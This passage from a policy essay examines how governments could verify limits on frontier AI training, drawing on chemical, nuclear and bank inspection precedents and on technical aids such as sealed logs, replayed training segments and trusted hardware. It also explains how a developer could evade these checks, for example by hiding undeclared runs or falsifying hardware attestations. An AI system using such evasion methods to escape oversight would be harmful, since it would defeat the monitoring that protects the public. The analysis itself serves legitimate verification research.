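Barnett and Scher accept that the threat of sabotage could slow AI development without much cooperation between governments. They still rate the risk of war in this situation as high and its stability as ambiguous. They think projects are probably visible enough now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change if training needed fewer.

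Fear of spies also makes foreign AI harder to follow. Developers that expect theft publish less, limit what their own staff can see and become wary of foreign visitors. China's reported travel warnings to AI researchers and Washington's June 2026 order against foreign users of Anthropic's models both seem to reflect this fear, at least in part. Commercial rivalry would have caused some of this secrecy anyway. The restrictions apply to lawful observers too, and a country with a small intelligence service loses more from them than the United States or China because it has fewer other ways to learn about foreign AI.

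## Inspections and the protection of commercial secrets

Governments that don't want to depend on spies can agree to inspections. For decades, inspectors have entered chemical plants, uranium enrichment plants, banks and nuclear power stations whose owners had secrets unrelated to what the inspectors needed to know. Treaties usually protect such secrets through managed access, which lets the host hide them but still requires it to answer the inspectors' questions.

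### Managed access at chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member state can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, to search a suspicious site in another member state, even if the host has never declared the site, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The rules for these "challenge inspections" are in the convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

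The requesting state names the site and the rule it thinks the host has broken. The team may not include citizens of either country, though the requesting state can send an observer. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. While the two sides negotiate over the site's boundary, inspectors photograph and log the vehicles that leave, and may search them. The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival, and the inspection then lasts up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

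Before the inspectors enter, the host points out what it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. It may then clear papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products. An inspector who tests a new pesticide can then confirm that it contains no nerve agent without learning what is in it. The OPCW's instruments have a "blinded" mode for this, which reports only matches with the OPCW's database. The host can also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all.

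A host that uses these protections to give less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the suspicion in another way, such as by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' report describes how much access and cooperation they received, so other governments will learn if the host was obstructive. The host can mark confidential material in the draft report, but the inspectorate decides what to remove, a power METR did not have when Anthropic redacted its assessment.

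Inspectors also have a personal duty of confidence. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, they may request only what they need and may not record unrelated information they come across by accident. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the organisation. The OPCW can keep sensitive photographs and plans locked up at the inspected site. Its director can discipline staff who leak information and, in serious cases, can waive their legal immunity.

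No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so nobody has seen whether the full procedure works when the host is hiding something. The OPCW has used similar protections in thousands of routine inspections of declared sites, which is good evidence that chemical companies can tolerate them.

Some of these methods would suit an AI data centre. An inspector can count racks of chips with every screen switched off. Random selection should work better there than at a chemical plant. If one of a plant's twenty buildings hides a weapons laboratory and inspectors choose five at random, they have a 25 percent chance of including it. A very large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so a random sample of chips is much more likely to include some of those in use.

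The inspection timetable and exit monitoring would be less useful for AI. A host may have five days between the notice and the deadline for access, which is enough time to stop a training run and delete its records. Inspectors may search departing lorries but not staff. That makes sense for tonnes of chemicals, but a staff member could carry model weights out on a portable drive.

### Short-notice visits to centrifuge halls

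A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate its isotopes. A plant connects thousands of centrifuges in groups called cascades. Cascades that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs if the operator rearranges the pipes or runs the gas through again, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wanted to see inside the cascade halls. The operators worried that visitors would learn how to build the machines, which would hurt their business and could help another country make a bomb. They had good reason to worry, because in the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan.

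*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disagreements, particularly over access, delayed a standard inspection method for more than ten years. Six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) set up the project in November 1980 with the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom. Even Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, which enriched uranium together, found it hard to agree. By late 1981 the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over the plant at Almelo.

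The negotiators had many alternatives. In the American contribution, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and purposes for a planned plant in Ohio. They judged 84 practicable and reduced these to ten example strategies. In one approach, the inspector would wait outside while plant staff carried her sealed instrument through the hall. She would then need proof that they had taken it to the right places and used it correctly. Gordon and colleagues considered this approach the most technically difficult and doubted that it was practicable.

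Menzel reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that the project concluded after two and a half years that the best solution was "limited-frequency unannounced access", which means occasional visits by inspectors to the cascade halls without warning. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* adds that the project wanted inspectors to use a "go/no-go" measurement and every technology holder to accept the same approach. Equal treatment mattered commercially because it meant no operator had to reveal more than its competitors did.

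*Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Laughter, McCowan and colleagues, 2012) describes how short-notice inspections work at these plants. The operator must open the cascade hall within two hours of notice. Inspectors follow a set route from which they can see the pipes but not sensitive technology, and the operator covers equipment or switches off displays. They look for new pipes by comparing the hall with photographs from its construction, which stay at the plant. They use an instrument on the product pipe to check whether the uranium is below 20 percent enrichment, the line between low- and high-enriched uranium. They also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium and take the samples away, a technique introduced after the original agreement.

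This arrangement has worked for about forty years, but it does not catch everything. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues argued in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* that the IAEA's methods needed improvement before they could detect undeclared production with adequate probability.

An AI developer could accept a similar two-hour rule. It would have less time to tidy up than under the chemical treaty, and inspectors could compare the building's cables with photographs kept on site. But this comparison would reveal less than it does in a cascade hall, which looks different after an operator has rearranged it for weapons work. Engineers can switch a cluster of chips from serving customers to training a new model without moving anything.

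The go/no-go instrument is the more useful precedent. Physicists build their expertise into the device beforehand, so an inspector needs to learn only one fact from it. The equivalent for AI would be a sealed test that reports only whether a model can do a certain dangerous task. As with an instrument carried by plant staff, the inspector would need to know what had been tested. Laughter and colleagues say that inspectors must be able to trace the pipe they measure back to the cascade. An AI tester would have to be sure that the sealed test had run on the developer's best model, not a weaker one.

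### Why the biological protocol collapsed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and from 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol to add them. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a full draft. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would have visited some declared sites at random and investigated other sites where a member suspected a violation. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and its overall approach, and the negotiations ended.

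American officials argued that the protocol would do little to catch cheats and would endanger both national security and confidential business information. The doubts about effectiveness were serious, because legitimate drug and vaccine plants use the same tanks as a weapons programme, a small quantity of germs can grow into a large one within days, and a host can sterilise a room before inspectors arrive.

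The American drug industry lobbied hard against random visits. It had more to fear from sampling than chemical companies did, because a few cells of a production strain may be enough to grow more of it. Model weights carry a similar risk.

Even so, commercial secrecy was probably not decisive. The negotiators had modelled the confidentiality rules on the chemical treaty and had at one stage reduced the disputed passages to four in the main article and six in its annex. European governments with large drug industries were willing to continue with Tóth's draft. Biodefence may have mattered more than American officials could say in public. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American projects, including a small germ factory that the Pentagon had built from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. The government called this work defensive, but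 an inspector might have disagreed.

The three objections are hard to separate because each restriction that protected a company or an army laboratory also made inspectors less likely to find anything.

Several governments, including those of Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Australia and Brazil, ran practice visits at laboratories and drug or vaccine plants in the 1990s. They generally reported that visitors could check a site's declaration without learning its commercial secrets. The hosts were cooperative and had no weapons to hide, so the trials tested the protection of secrets better than the detection of violations. American companies became warier of routine visits after a less friendly experience in 1994, when Russian officials visited Pfizer sites in the United States under a separate arrangement with the American and British governments.

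AI inspections could fail for a similar mix of reasons. Developers would object to revealing their methods, and armies and intelligence agencies that use the same models or data centres would object to any visit. Practice visits with willing developers would address the developers' objection more easily than the objection from armies and intelligence agencies.

### Inspectors who stay

Some domestic regulators keep inspectors at a company permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It has normally stationed at least two at each operating site and limited their posting to seven years. Its rules require the plant to give them offices and the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid staff from warning colleagues that an inspector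 is on the way.

The largest American banks have far bigger resident teams. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff of another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), worked inside JPMorgan Chase. By law, OCC examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Both agencies move senior examiners to other banks every few years. An examiner who has held a senior role in examining a bank may not take a job there for a year after leaving the regulator.

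The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports after removing security details and trade secrets, so anyone abroad can read them. Bank examination reports, by contrast, are confidential, and even the bank may not publish its own. But American law lets bank regulators share confidential findings with foreign regulators that promise to protect them, and supervisors of large international banks meet regularly to share them. Foreign governments would probably learn more about AI from a system like the one for banks, if they could join it.

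Inspectors who spend years with a company may begin to see things its way, a problem economists call capture. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that they deferred too much to the banks, and one person he interviewed reported seeing capture set in within three weeks. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed dismissed in 2012, later released secret recordings of colleagues who seemed reluctant to confront Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her for her findings, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

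Some failures have causes other than capture. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than 6 billion dollars on trades by its chief investment office, where regulators had placed none of their 110 or so people. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, acid ate through most of the thickness of the reactor's steel lid over several years while resident inspectors were on site. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency for letting the plant delay a safety inspection, partly to spare its owner the cost. The weakness there was at headquarters, so rotating the inspectors would not have fixed it.

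These cases suggest that an AI inspector should be free to choose where to look, and that her agency must be willing to act on what she finds. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American regimes for security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and similarly finds that weak verification or weak penalties leave gaps in compliance. Its strictest option for AI, which would also burden the industry most, would combine in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports, and government teams that try to break into the developer's systems. A break-in test is a good way to find out how well a developer guards its weights, because the testers don't need to learn how the model works.

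The gap between industry and government pay would make regulatory capture worse in AI than in banking or nuclear power. A developer can offer a capable inspector several times her government salary, and a one-year ban on taking such a job may not stop her from considering it.

### Checking a limit on training

Suppose a developer claims that it has carried out no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP at one of its sites in the past 90 days. An inspector can check this without knowing everything that happened there. She needs to show only that too little unexplained chip time remains for such a run:

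unverified chip-hours × FLOP per chip-hour < limit.

A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. Each chip is capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40 percent utilisation it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, and the site can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 69 million chip-hours, or 32 percent of the total, so the developer must account for the other 68 percent to rule out a hidden run of that size. If the inspector thinks a skilled cheat might reach 60 percent utilisation, the developer must account for 79 percent.

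The inspector also has to add up the unexplained chip-hours across the developer's sites. If 30 percent of the chip-hours at each of three such sites were unexplained, the developer could have used them to train a model with 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A training run might also continue from one 90-day period into the next, so she would have to carry the unexplained hours forward.

The table lists what she would need to see. It follows the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart.

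| What the inspector must establish | What she sees | What the developer can hide | Possible technical aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips the site has | Racks and delivery records | Screens, customers and all code | Seals and cameras |
| Whether the chips can work as one large cluster | Network cables and switches | All code | Limits on data flow between groups of chips |
| What the developer says the chips did | A fingerprint of each log entry | The entries themselves | Sealed logs |
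| Whether the log is true | "Match" or "no match" for random samples | Weights, data and code | Repeating the samples in a trusted data centre |
| Whether the tested model is the real one | A second fingerprint | The weights | A sealed area inside the chip |

To keep a sealed log, the developer records each day what its chips did and sends the inspectorate a hash, a short code calculated from the record. The hash reveals nothing about the record, but any later change to the record would produce a different hash. The developer therefore cannot alter the record unnoticed when an inspector announces a visit.

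An unaltered log may still have been false from the beginning. Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which inspectors choose short segments of a declared training run and repeat them on other computers. The developer supplies the saved model, the data and the settings for each segment, and the inspectors learn only whether the result agrees with the log. To disguise a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the example, the developer would have to falsify about 32 percent of its chip-hours. If inspectors repeated ten segments chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one false one would be

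1 − (1 − 0.32)¹⁰ ≈ 98 percent.

It is hard to find somewhere to repeat the segments, because they contain the developer's most valuable secrets and both sides would have to trust that the second data centre leaks nothing. Training often repeats calculations to save memory, so the chips may have done more work than the log shows, and a dishonest developer could hide other work in that gap.

A developer could avoid handing over any code by limiting the connections between its chips. In large training runs, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. Chips that answer customers' questions can work in small groups and send out only text. Inspectors could therefore check that each group of, say, 128 chips has fast connections inside it and only a slow one to the outside. However, the slow connection would make it harder to offer images or video, and better methods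 of training over slow connections could make the limit ineffective.

Power use is another clue to whether chips are training a model or serving customers. A developer might disguise training as work for customers by accepting a 20 percent loss of efficiency, which a government could tolerate. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting an inspector read the code once while recording how much power the chips draw as they run it. Afterwards the inspector would monitor only the power, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed.

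*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a simpler method, in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the chip's work. A late answer may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run, but it could also be busy with something harmless, so a late answer is only a reason to ask questions.

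None of these checks deals with chips that the developer never declared. They also become less reassuring as training grows more efficient.

### How soon could the technical aids be ready?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes rough estimates of how feasible each aid is and how long it would take to develop.

| Technical aid | Feasibility | Time needed | Main weakness |
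|---|---|---|---|
| Log of chip use | High | Less than 1 year | Proves little until someone checks it |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Less than 1 year | Better training over slow connections |
| Power patterns matched to known code | High | Less than 2 years | An inspector must sometimes read the code |
| Adding up unverified chip-hours | Medium | Less than 1 year | Chips may do more work than the log shows |
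| Sealed area that identifies the tested model | Medium | 1 to 4 years | Physical attacks on the chip |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Medium | 1 to 5 years | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Tamper-proof monitor attached to each chip | Medium | 2 to 5 years | Needs large-scale production of new hardware |

The time estimates date from November 2024 and assume that somebody does the work. No government is known to have used any of these aids since then to check a foreign developer. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they describe are not ready. They also assume that the cheat is a determined state, so a method that fails their standard might still be good enough to check an ordinary company.

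Engineers have made the most practical progress with trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's data from the other. A government could put its secret test questions inside, the developer could add its weights, and only the score would come out. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this with UK AISI and Anthropic. The trial used harmless questions and GPT-2, an old public model, so it showed that the procedure works but not that it would protect a valuable model.

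A machine is harder to protect from an owner who can open it. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company used equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars to extract secret keys from the sealed areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, an attacker could falsify reports of what a machine was running, including a machine with Nvidia's AI chips. A developer under inspection owns the building and has plenty of time to tamper with the hardware, so inspectors would have to guard it with cameras and seals as well.

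A cryptographic proof would not depend on the hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another, without showing the data, that a calculation followed certain rules. In 2024 a team of cryptographers took 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. DeepSeek's V3 uses 3,700 times as many parameters for every token, and training takes a very large number of steps. These proofs are far too slow for a frontier training run, though they might soon be useful for proving small claims.

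Scher and Thiergart emphasise that access can replace technology. Two governments that wanted to start monitoring immediately could send people to count chips, inspect cables and read code, though only reading the code would reveal many secrets.

### What an inspector remembers

An inspector can walk past a covered centrifuge and leave without knowing how to build one. Even if the cover slipped, she would see only a metal cylinder. To copy it, she would need the exact dimensions, the alloys and the names of suppliers. A. Q. Khan, who copied centrifuges for Pakistan, worked from drawings and other documents.

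Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough to remember, so an inspector could leak them without copying anything. She might see in the training code that the developer shows its model certain data last, or rewards it in an unusual way. Mentioning this to a friend at another company may save that company months of failed experiments. Covering the sensitive code would not work, because she must read that code to judge whether it is training a model.

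An inspector's expertise increases the risk to commercial secrets. A developer could easily mislead an inspector who knows little about AI, though she would remember little of value. An inspector who understands the code well enough to spot a deception also knows which details are new. Many people with that skill have worked for a frontier developer or could join one next.

Some of what a developer wants to protect is too large for an inspector to memorise, including a model's weights, a huge collection of training data and the software that keeps thousands of chips running together. An idea is easier to remember, but it may lose its value within a year or two as competitors discover it independently. The five years of silence that the OPCW requires of former inspectors would therefore outlast the value of most of what an AI inspector learned. But a developer could rarely prove that a rival's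 new method came from a former inspector. The OPCW also accepts no liability for leaks by its staff, and companies with a billion-dollar method to lose would probably refuse that term.

Governments could choose inspectors from countries that have no frontier developer, following the Chemical Weapons Convention, which keeps citizens of both the accusing and the accused state off the team. But few such people have the necessary experience, and they can change employers or move abroad. Scher and Thiergart mention inspectors who live at the site and have limited contact with their home country. That would greatly restrict the inspectors' private lives and would only delay a leak, because most of them would eventually go home.

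A better approach is for experts from both sides to write the test and check each other's work in advance, and for people with less specialised knowledge to make the visit, as the go/no-go instrument allowed for centrifuges. The inspectors could run the test, leave with the result and call in an expert only if something looked wrong. This suits a question that both sides can define beforehand, such as whether a run exceeded a limit. It would not have suited METR's question about the pace of research at Anthropic, which required interviewing employees and judging which answers to believe, and a sealed instrument cannot do that.
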